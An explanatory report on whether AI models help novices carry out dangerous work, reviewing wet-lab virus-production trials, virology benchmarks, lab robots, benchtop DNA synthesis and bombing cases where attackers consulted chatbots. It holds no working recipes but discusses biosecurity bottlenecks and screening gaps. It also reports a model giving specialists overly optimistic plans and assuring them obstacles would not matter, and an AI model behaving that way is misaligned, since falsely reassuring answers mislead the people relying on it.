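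By the model's estimate, AI multiplied success at the core tasks by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 at each of three independent stages, nearly three times as many people would finish all three, but the stages were far from independent. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have managed both. Four people in one group and five in the other did. Some people were evidently much better at laboratory work than others, and they account for most of the completed sequences in both groups.

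### How far people got

With so few people finishing, the trial can say more about partial progress. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people passed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, and the exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary uses a different count, with the AI group ahead at 16 of 17 steps.)

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 22 steps aren't separate tests. Anyone who passes the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over to every later step. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

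More people in the AI group also started the tasks. Beginners can get stuck finding an approach and identifying the materials before they do any practical work, and a chatbot seems to have made those steps easier. Someone with more than eight weeks, or with a friend who could take over at the difficult point, might turn this head start into a finished project.

Progress towards a bottleneck matters much less if the person can't get past it. In cloning, the AI group led at every step until the last, where it finished slightly behind. Measuring only the earlier steps would have shown a consistent benefit from AI, even though it produced no extra successes.

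### What people got from the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. People who used the models more were not reliably more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Uploading more photographs for the models to examine didn't predict success either, and 40% of the group never uploaded one.

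The models' advice may still have been useful. People ask for more help when they are stuck, so heavy use can be a sign of trouble even if the advice helps. The estimate is also very uncertain, and is consistent with heavier use bringing either a substantial benefit or a modest disadvantage. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may need more skill in questioning models than a four-hour course can give them. They also checked whether AI helped some kinds of people more, such as those with more biology experience, and found no such difference, although a trial of this size could easily miss one.

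The conversations with the models provide better clues. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture, where the AI group had its largest lead. Cloning required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific parts, and they often got these wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the controls did, but they were about equally likely to request the right ones.

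The results for the two tasks also don't fit a simple account of tacit knowledge. Laboratory workers usually learn cell culture from a mentor, because it depends on careful handling and on recognising healthy cells by eye. The researchers therefore expected beginners to find it hard, but more than half of the controls taught themselves. Cloning was much harder, even though an important part of it can be solved on a screen. These results fit Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can learn basic bench skills in weeks.

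Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may teach handling skills and show what healthy cells look like better than text does. The control group could watch the same videos, so any benefit from AI had to come on top of a free source that already taught practical skills well.

These ratings are opinions, not measurements of usefulness. People also rated each model separately, so the ratings may understate how useful the models were in combination. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI group seems to have been disappointed with the models and not just with the work.

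### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Most people attributed the trial's main result to beginners' lack of practical skill or to models that weren't good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, tried to separate these explanations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going back to the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before the practical part of cloning, participants had to choose which of the supplied parts to combine and which method to use, and the researchers concentrated on this choice. All the necessary information was available on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

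In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many people had requested several parts, including some wrong ones, which they then used at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what each person had used in their last attempt.

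| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right parts | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

So 31 of the 60 people who requested materials ended up with a combination that would have failed however well they handled it. The other 29 could have succeeded in their last attempt, and 12 did. Among those 29, the success rate at the practical stage was 41%, about twice the original figure.

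The 41% success rate may be too high for beginners in general. Choosing the right parts took care and understanding, and the 29 people who managed it may also have been better at the bench. The practical success rate among all 60 would be 20% if the other 31 would all have failed, and 41% if they would have done as well as the 29. The true figure is probably in between, although it could be higher, because some of the 29 may have found the right combination so late that they ran out of time to practise.

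The reanalysis weakens the claim that tacit knowledge explains the result, but the practical work is still a barrier. Even with the right parts and a workable method, 17 of the 29 people failed. Some of them may also have followed bad advice about the bench work, so a lack of manual skill may not explain all 17 failures.

By a rough calculation, better advice on this one decision might have about doubled the number of successes in the AI group. If all 60 people had used the right parts and method, and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the controls. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the people who chose badly were as capable at the bench as those who chose well.

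The controls succeeded at cloning about as often as the people using AI, so they must have had plenty of trouble of their own. The models' mistakes therefore don't mean that people would have been better off without AI. The bad advice is a better explanation for why AI didn't help with this task than for any drop in success.

### The same problem with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found. On the cloning decision, the newer models recommended the right parts and the right method. They also gave much better answers to poorly written prompts. This may matter as much to beginners as the extra knowledge, because someone who doesn't understand a problem usually can't describe it well.

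These tests measured the models' advice, and nobody tried the new advice in a laboratory. The trials of test questions showed that novices often do worse than the models they are using. But this decision has a short, definite answer that a person can copy, so novices should find better advice easier to use here than for a skill such as judging whether cells look healthy.

Other laboratory decisions remain difficult for the newest models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five of them on 20 decisions from real research in drug discovery and genomics. The models saw only the records from before each decision and had to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria.

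The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An experienced scientist might give such a hint without thinking, but a beginner wouldn't know that the models needed one.

The low scores are partly due to how Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, designed it. The researchers reworked any task that was too easy for a model, and they based the criteria on what the laboratory had decided, even though another choice might sometimes have been reasonable. Research decisions are also more open-ended than following an established procedure. The results are therefore better evidence of whether AI can direct a new project than of whether it can help a beginner complete a known one.

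### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, looks more closely at beginners using AI. The researchers recruited ten employees with no wet-lab experience. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, an older model than those in the large trial, and five had only the internet. Both groups attempted the same standard three-day procedure.

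On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. Nearly all the difference arose on the second day. Four of the people without AI reached that day and only one of them passed it, while three of the five people with AI passed it. Everyone who reached the third day succeeded.

If four of ten people succeed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the results are consistent with uplift but that the study was too small to establish it.

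The results after a second attempt are even less clear. The paper reports that four of the five people with AI and three of the five controls had succeeded by then, but it also reports that only one more control succeeded on the second attempt, which would bring the total to two. Experts also briefly helped anyone who was stuck, for example with wording another prompt, so the success rates in both groups may be higher than they would be for people working alone.

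The researchers' observations are more useful than the totals. In early sessions they tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video, speech and text, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. These instructions seemed to be based on guesses about what the machine looked like. Written instructions can fail in the same way when their author has never seen the reader's equipment. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, which the researchers encouraged people to use in a mode that searches the web at length.

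People also found the video and speech distracting and mostly relied on the text, although o1's answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. YouTube's high ratings in the larger trial are consistent with this, because a recorded demonstration shows somebody doing the task successfully, while a chatbot has to interpret what its camera shows.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing future trials into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. A person who failed on the first day would then still provide information about the third, which would show more clearly which stage most limits success. Hong and colleagues did some of this by supplying the parts for virus production, so people didn't have to succeed at cloning first.

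The Los Alamos researchers also advise against designing such studies around statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary too much. That makes sense for a pilot study of how people use a model, but it is poor advice for deciding whether AI increases success. The more people vary, the larger a trial has to be to distinguish the effect of AI from differences in talent.

### What the trial left out

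A real project would be harder than the large trial. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some tasks, especially cloning. Participants never had to join the stages into one continuous project. The virus they made is also easier to produce than influenza, according to Active Site. Someone who could do all three core tasks might still be unable to set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project.

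Other conditions may have made AI look less useful than it could be. The researchers let participants use the models only during sessions and prohibited studying at home. In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes that such trials measure both what a model can do and how well people use it. People may get better at using AI, and other companies may build tools that make its help easier to apply. Righetti says that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

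It is also unclear whether beginners are the people to worry about most. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on the trial, argues that beginners may be the wrong group to measure. Neither trial tested trained biologists, so neither can show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. The group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts with the results for the three core tasks.

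| Who predicted | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much the models would help them. The virology experts were the least accurate. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed even without AI, more than four times the actual rate. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. However, the groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

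The surprise helps show how people had been judging the risk. Righetti notes that o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial gives little support for the natural inference that a beginner with such a model would do well.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

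A modest change seems right for a trial with so few successes, especially since an outbreak depends on more than laboratory skill. The forecasters also said that if 25% of people with AI and 5% of controls completed the core tasks in a future trial, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. In their judgement, a fivefold difference in completion rates would roughly double the risk.

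### The next trial

No public wet-lab trial seems to have tested beginners with models from 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, but it involves earlier models and leaves out the most important numbers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute is studying how AI affects success in the wet lab and hopes to publish more of the results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model.

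This statement doesn't establish uplift without a success rate for a control group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the controls succeeded at cell culture without AI, though many people would have called it a hard wet-lab task.

The institute does report that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Its staff tried out some AI-generated procedures in a laboratory to check their scoring. This supports the scores, but it didn't test whether the non-experts could have carried out their own procedures.

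Developers release new models faster than trials can test them. Righetti says that the large trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and that four new leading models came out while it was under way. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating some biology benchmarks. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests in between. This would work best for models that stay on a developer's own servers, because the developer could strengthen their safeguards if a trial found a problem, but could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

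After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many people had failed at cloning because of a choice that newer models get right. If better advice doubled the success rate at cloning, and the rate for the whole sequence doubled with it, about 10% of people with AI would finish. A trial with 75 people in each group would probably still be too small to distinguish that rate from the 6.6% who finished without AI.

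## What can follow-up questions and machines add to written steps?

Unlike a manual, a chatbot can adapt its instructions to the user's equipment, interpret a photograph, suggest why an attempt failed and propose what to try next. This can prevent many failed attempts, but only if the user notices the problem and describes it well enough. Machines can also do some of the physical work, although in recent tests people still had to set up and supervise them.

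Anthropic argues that the ability to answer follow-up questions makes AI different from a website, which can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models take seconds to write a laboratory procedure suited to the reader's knowledge, while a human expert takes several hours. This speed probably matters more for the revisions a person needs after each failure than for the original procedure, which they need only once.

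### Fixing a failed loaf

Suppose someone follows a bread recipe and the loaf comes out flat and dense. They send a chatbot a photograph and ask what went wrong. The yeast may have been old, the kitchen cold, or the rising time too short or too long. A good recipe book lists these causes. A chatbot can also help narrow them down, for instance by asking whether the dough rose at all before baking. It then suggests a change, and the baker tries again and reports the result.

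| Stage | What the baker has to do | How bad advice can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See that the dough has barely grown | The baker doesn't know how much it should grow, so never asks |
| Reporting | Mention the cold kitchen and the age of the yeast | The chatbot guesses from the photograph and sounds certain |
| Diagnosing | Check the explanation against what happened | The explanation is plausible and the baker has no other |
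| Trying again | Change one thing and leave the rest alone | Several things change, so nobody can tell which one mattered |
| Judging the result | Compare the new loaf with the old one | The loaf improves for some other reason |

The mistake in the last row is the hardest to catch. Suppose a loaf fails to rise because the kitchen is cold, but the chatbot blames the yeast, which is fine, and recommends using more. The extra yeast partly makes up for the cold, so the next loaf rises and the baker decides the chatbot was right. The baker can't discover the mistake until July, when the same recipe rises too fast in a warm kitchen and collapses.

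Good advice helps more when each attempt takes longer. If four causes are equally likely and each new loaf tests one of them, a baker who tries them in random order needs 2.5 loaves on average. If the chatbot's first suggestion is right 70% of the time, and the baker tries the other three at random when it's wrong, the average falls to 1.6. Saving about one loaf hardly matters, but in a project where each attempt takes a month, the same advice would save nearly a month on average every time something went wrong.

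### A test of unwritten laboratory knowledge

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can give this kind of help with virus research. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

For *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. Non-experts then tried to answer them with a web search, and SecureBio threw out the ones they got right. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

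The web-search check makes the VCT more relevant to uplift than most knowledge tests, because a model that does well gives answers a non-expert couldn't easily find. But the test leaves out the most hazardous material, and researchers do beneficial work every day with the techniques it covers. SecureBio itself points out that the scores don't measure danger.

For comparison, SecureBio gave virologists only the questions that matched their own specialities.

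| Who answered | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | Original study | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 55% |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test. The Claude scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, and the differences between them mean little. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test, and Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version.

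Specialists got fewer than a quarter of the questions right in their own field, which seems odd. The images don't explain it, because Reflection reports an expert score of 21.1% for the text-only questions. Strict marking is probably part of the reason, since people get credit only if they select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, as in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. If each question had five independent statements, someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would get about 22% of questions right, and someone who judged 90% correctly would get about 59%. A large gap in scores can therefore come from a fairly modest difference in judgement.

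Working virologists can also consult colleagues. SecureBio's author, a virologist, recalls showing several colleagues pictures of a failed experiment before deciding what to do. Each answer in the VCT is what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists. If so, using a model is more like consulting many fairly good virologists than one brilliant one, which is still very useful. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, so some of the models' remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

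### Asking a question that has an answer

The person who writes a VCT question has already done much of the troubleshooting, because they have noticed that something is wrong and worked out which details to include. An experienced baker might ask why dough that doubled in forty minutes then tore during shaping, and those details nearly give the answer. A beginner asks why the bread is flat. A model could answer the experienced baker's question perfectly and still be little use to the beginner.

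SecureBio accepts some of this objection. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only an expert could help. That's plausible, but the beginner still has to recognise when they have reached that point.

The trial by Zhang and colleagues suggests that novices miss some of the benefit of using a model even when somebody else writes the question. Novices using leading models got 27.7% of the expert-written troubleshooting questions right, while o3, one of those models, scored 43.8% by itself on the full VCT, though the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard. People who also had to write the question would probably have got less from the models.

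The UK AI Security Institute tried to avoid this problem by writing questions the way a beginner would. Each question combined a photograph with the sort of text a novice might send when a procedure wasn't working. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three sets of questions, and in mid-2025 a model outscored them for the first time. This approach addresses the complaint about wording well, but the complaint about noticing less well, since the researchers decided what was worth photographing.

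In its laboratory studies, the institute found that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no reliable link between use and success. The institute's result may only mean that persistent people both ask more questions and do better work.

When a model sounds optimistic, users can fail to see that they need to ask a follow-up question. When specialists tested Mythos 5.1, it gave them optimistic plans and assured them that practical obstacles wouldn't be a problem. It readily revised a plan if they objected, so a better answer was often available, but only to someone who already suspected that the first one was wrong. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Anthropic's science fellows found that the model did push back on weak ideas, but that they needed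 their subject knowledge to word questions that got useful answers.

Anthropic also describes an exercise designed to include skilled questioning. Five biologists with PhD-level training each worked with an expert in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

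Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model added, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it. The specialists' main advantage was spotting technical problems the model hadn't mentioned. Trained people can apparently make a lot of progress outside their own field when they have a model and a partner who is good at questioning it, but a novice working alone has no such partner and no training in a related field.

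### Better procedures for skilled hands

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) tested GPT-5 with feedback from a real laboratory. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for molecular cloning, the DNA assembly task that most beginners failed in the large trial. Human scientists did all the lab work and sent back the results, which GPT-5 used to propose the next changes. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave GPT-5 no ideas.

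GPT-5 proposed 44 versions of one stage over five rounds and 13 versions of another in a single batch. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA.

The 79-fold improvement is in how much a working procedure yields, not in how many people can get it to work, so it isn't a risk ratio. A novice who had chosen the wrong parts, as about half of those who requested materials in the large trial did, would still get nothing. The improvement is valuable to laboratories that need very large numbers of copies, but OpenAI doesn't expect the new version of the first stage to compete with the simpler standard method for most purposes.

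The project also didn't measure uplift, because it had no control group of scientists trying to improve the procedure without GPT-5. The best comparison is with earlier work. At the first stage, GPT-5's version was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one, while the most notable earlier improvement that OpenAI cites was about 2.5-fold. Most of the total gain came from a simple change at the other stage, which alone gave a 36-fold gain, and other researchers had already reported a similar idea. So GPT-5 did roughly what a good specialist might have done, which is impressive and much faster than waiting for the specialist.

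The scientists contributed judgment as well as lab work. They measured each version only once in the first round of screening, and when they retested the eight best, many of the gains shrank. This usually happens when people pick the best of many single measurements, because some high results are due to chance. Trained staff know to repeat the measurement, but a person working alone with little material or patience might base the next month's work on a chance result.

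OpenAI has since developed GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports that the model scored 63.2% on a test of linking changes in real laboratory procedures to their outcomes, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. Better predictions should help scientists who can run experiments properly waste fewer of them, but the test involved no users.

### Can machines replace hand skill?

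Robots might remove some of the need for somatic tacit knowledge, the bodily skill that text can't easily teach. How much this would help a beginner depends on how much their lack of manual skill was holding them back. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot trial in which eight people attempted basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. The trial was small and the tasks were easy, so this is weak evidence, though it agrees with the cell-culture results in the larger trial.

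As part of its cloning project, OpenAI tested a robot that turns plain-English instructions into movements. The robot and human scientists each ran the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements to it. The new version worked 2.13 times as well as the standard one when the robot ran it and 2.39 times as well when the scientists did. The robot's results were good enough to show which procedure was better, but it got only about a tenth as many successful results overall as the scientists. The lower yield might not matter to someone who needed only one success.

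Robots also need programs, and AI models are already good at writing them. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. Biologists with at least two years of programming experience averaged 20% on the task without AI, while two of the newest models got full marks in all ten attempts.

The researchers then used an older model, o4-mini-high, to run a real robot. A human assistant photographed the robot's work surface, told the model where everything was, loaded its programs and passed back any error messages. The model usually fixed an error as soon as it received the message, and all three experiments produced the right DNA. The model did better here than in the simulator, where it didn't always check its own work.

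The feedback was unusually good because a failed program produces an exact error message, which the assistant can copy without understanding it. The baker with the flat loaf gets no such message. Automation may therefore help beginners by turning some of the failures that a person has to notice into failures that software reports, a benefit that has little to do with robot arms. It can't do this for every failure. A robot will run a valid program even when a tube holds the wrong liquid, so the assistant still had to say what was in each tube.

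A RAND study looked at an earlier stage, getting the DNA. A benchtop DNA synthesiser makes short pieces of DNA to order in the user's own laboratory. According to the summary *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), the researchers gave AI agents based on eight models simulated synthesiser controls. They asked the agents to design the pieces for a harmless glowing protein and for a gene from a virus.

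Models released before GPT-5 consistently missed one requirement, so their pieces wouldn't have fitted together. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, including expert review. A few lines of code would have fixed the older models' mistake, so being able to spot an error again makes a large practical difference.

RAND's researchers also had one harmless design made and tested in a laboratory, and bacteria carrying it glowed green. The agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes. The design came from an agent using o3, one of the models that usually missed the requirement, so this success is good evidence that an AI design can work but weaker evidence that o3's designs generally did. Four of the models refused every request involving the virus. The researchers warn against treating those refusals as effective protection, because they did not seriously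 try to get past them.

So the agents took over some specialised design work, which matters because wrong design choices had ruined many attempts in the beginners' trial. But the researchers had already selected the parts the agents worked from, and the study didn't test whether a beginner could have assembled the pieces or made the minor changes.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that all the improvements came from work on a single protein. When the team tried twelve others, a common test could detect only six. A unit-conversion error in the code once left a whole plate of samples without the ingredients it needed, and the plate produced nothing. People still had to supervise changes to the procedure and handle the chemicals.

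In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects AI agents to coordinate more of this work, from planning an experiment to running it on automated equipment and improving the next attempt. The results from OpenAI, Ginkgo and SecureBio make that forecast reasonable for laboratories that already have the equipment and staff.

A lone novice who buys a robot no longer has to learn to handle small amounts of liquid, which takes days or weeks, but does have to pay for the machine, install it and keep it working. Sending the work to an automated laboratory avoids those problems but involves other people, who may ask what it's for. Carter notes in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* that central suppliers make nearly all synthetic DNA and carry out screening before they sell it. Machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory could weaken that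 check, which may matter more than any reduction in the hand skill needed.

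## Does the answer differ for explosives, poisons and computer attacks?

Most trials so far concern biology, where someone with good instructions still has weeks or months of physical work to do. Bombs usually take less skill to build, and people have built them from published instructions without AI. In a computer attack, a model can do much of the work by writing a working program that the attacker can use directly. Investigators now often find that attackers consulted a chatbot, but they can rarely say whether it made the attackers more capable.

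| Kind of harm | What a correct answer supplies | What the person still has to do | When mistakes show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing or shooting | Little that the person needs | Get a weapon and reach the victims | Rarely matters |
| Explosives | A recipe and a plan | Get the supplies, build the device and avoid an accident | Often only during the attack |
| Poisons | A recipe | Make or obtain the poison and get it to the victims | Often only during the attack |
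| Biological weapons | A laboratory procedure | Weeks or months of skilled work | Often days or weeks later |
| Computer attacks | A working program | Find a vulnerable target and avoid being traced | Often within seconds |

These are rough generalisations, because building a small, crude bomb is very different from building a large, reliable one, and stealing one password is very different from shutting down a power grid.

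### Bomb and poison manuals

After al-Qaeda lost its training camps in Afghanistan in 2001, many people feared that online manuals would replace them. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, argued that manuals were a poor substitute. He distinguished *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that a manual can convey fairly well, from *metis*, practical knowledge that comes from experience. Metis overlaps with tacit knowledge but also includes street sense, such as noticing that a shopkeeper has become suspicious.

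Published recipes can also be wrong. *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which William Powell wrote at 19 largely from library research, is notorious for errors that endanger the reader. In 2011 newspapers reported that British intelligence had replaced the bomb instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine with recipes for cupcakes. No public study seems to have tested what share of such recipes work, so it's hard to say how often failures were caused by bad instructions rather than bad workmanship.

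There is less evidence about poisons. When police raided a London flat in 2003, they found handwritten poison recipes and announced that they had also found traces of a poison. Government scientists later established that there was no poison. The man who had copied out the recipes went to prison, but nobody learned whether he could have followed them. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with a chemical weapon, but it had money and trained chemists that few poisoners have.

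Neither education nor hands-on training guarantees success with explosives. In 2007 a doctor and an engineer left two car bombs in central London, and neither went off. Faisal Shahzad learned bomb-making from militants in Pakistan, but his car bomb in Times Square still failed in 2010. Shahzad's failure counts against a simple version of Kenney's argument, although a few days at a camp may be too short to acquire much metis.

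Anders Behring Breivik is the strongest counterexample. He had no military training, worked alone on a rented farm and relied heavily on instructions he found online. In July 2011 his bomb killed eight people in Oslo, and he then killed 69 more in a shooting on the island of Utøya. His diary describes nearly three months of work on the farm, including many setbacks and a small test. He had privacy, money and enough time to recover from mistakes, which many plotters lack.

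The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, had a copy of the al-Qaeda magazine with its bomb instructions intact. Prosecutors still argued that the brothers would have had trouble building such bombs without training or help. Investigators never identified a helper, so the brothers may have been more capable than the prosecutors thought.

Breivik's case shows that written instructions can be enough for a determined novice. He succeeded without a chatbot, so his case doesn't show that one would have helped him much, though it might have saved him a few weeks. A greater worry is that a chatbot could help someone less patient who would otherwise have given up.

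### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was barely damaged, according to MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). The local sheriff called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the US in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device.

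Police said Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he needed, where he could buy supplies, and whether a particular way of setting off the explosive would work. ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) reports that investigators hadn't established what set off the explosion, so they couldn't say whether the chatbot's advice on how to set it off had made any difference.

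OpenAI said ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information that was already public, along with warnings. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for questions like these. He may also have learned something about explosives in the army. Atkinson (2025) reports in *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* that experts disagreed about how much ChatGPT's role should worry people, and that Livelsberger asked his questions the day before he rented the truck. That timing looks more like a quick search than a course of instruction. ChatGPT probably saved him some time, and there is no good evidence that it did more.

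In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, damaging buildings on several blocks. Federal authorities said that he and an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, had used an AI chat program to help plan the attack, according to news summaries in the AI Incident Database. Bartkus asked the program about explosives in January, three days before Park visited him, according to the criminal complaint cited in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025).

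Park may have mattered more than the chatbot. He was charged with paying for and shipping large quantities of a chemical used to make explosives, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. If the charges were right, Bartkus had help getting supplies, which are probably a bottleneck and which a chatbot can't provide. Park made his first purchases in October 2022, according to the complaint, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An official also compared one recipe in the case to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, so at least some of the same information was available from older sources.

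The program may still have corrected a mistake that would have ruined the bomb, but the public record doesn't include enough of the conversation to tell. A trial might have revealed more, but Park died in custody that June, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*.

### More cases, but little evidence of uplift

Police and researchers have reported many more cases since then. In *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), researchers at ICCT, a counter-terrorism centre in The Hague, count at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. One recent suspect is a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 over an alleged plan to attack a school. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism found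 that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

Some of these uses had little to do with ability. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before he stabbed classmates at a Finnish school in May 2025. Help with a manifesto doesn't make someone more able to carry out a stabbing. A chatbot might instead make an attack more likely by agreeing with someone's grievances. That would be a serious harm, but it isn't uplift, and step-by-step answers have no special role in it.

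We should also expect more cases as chatbots become more popular. If half of all adults ask a chatbot about their projects, perhaps half of attackers will too, even if the answers make no difference to them. To detect uplift from such records, researchers would need to know whether attackers who used AI succeeded more often than similar attackers who didn't. Even then, a higher success rate might only mean that more capable attackers were more likely to use AI.

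Experts who follow these groups disagree about how much the models matter. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that would-be attackers can find bomb-making information elsewhere fairly easily, and that AI alone is unlikely to make attacks more successful. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, agrees that a determined person will eventually find most of the information. He worries more about the speed of AI and its ability to hold a conversation, which he says make it a "bomb-making coach" rather than a manual.

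Hadley's distinction is important, but a coach can help more when there are failed attempts to ask about. A person who builds one bomb in secret may never have a failed attempt, though the coach can still answer questions beforehand and catch a mistake in the plan. It can do much more for a group that builds and uses many devices.

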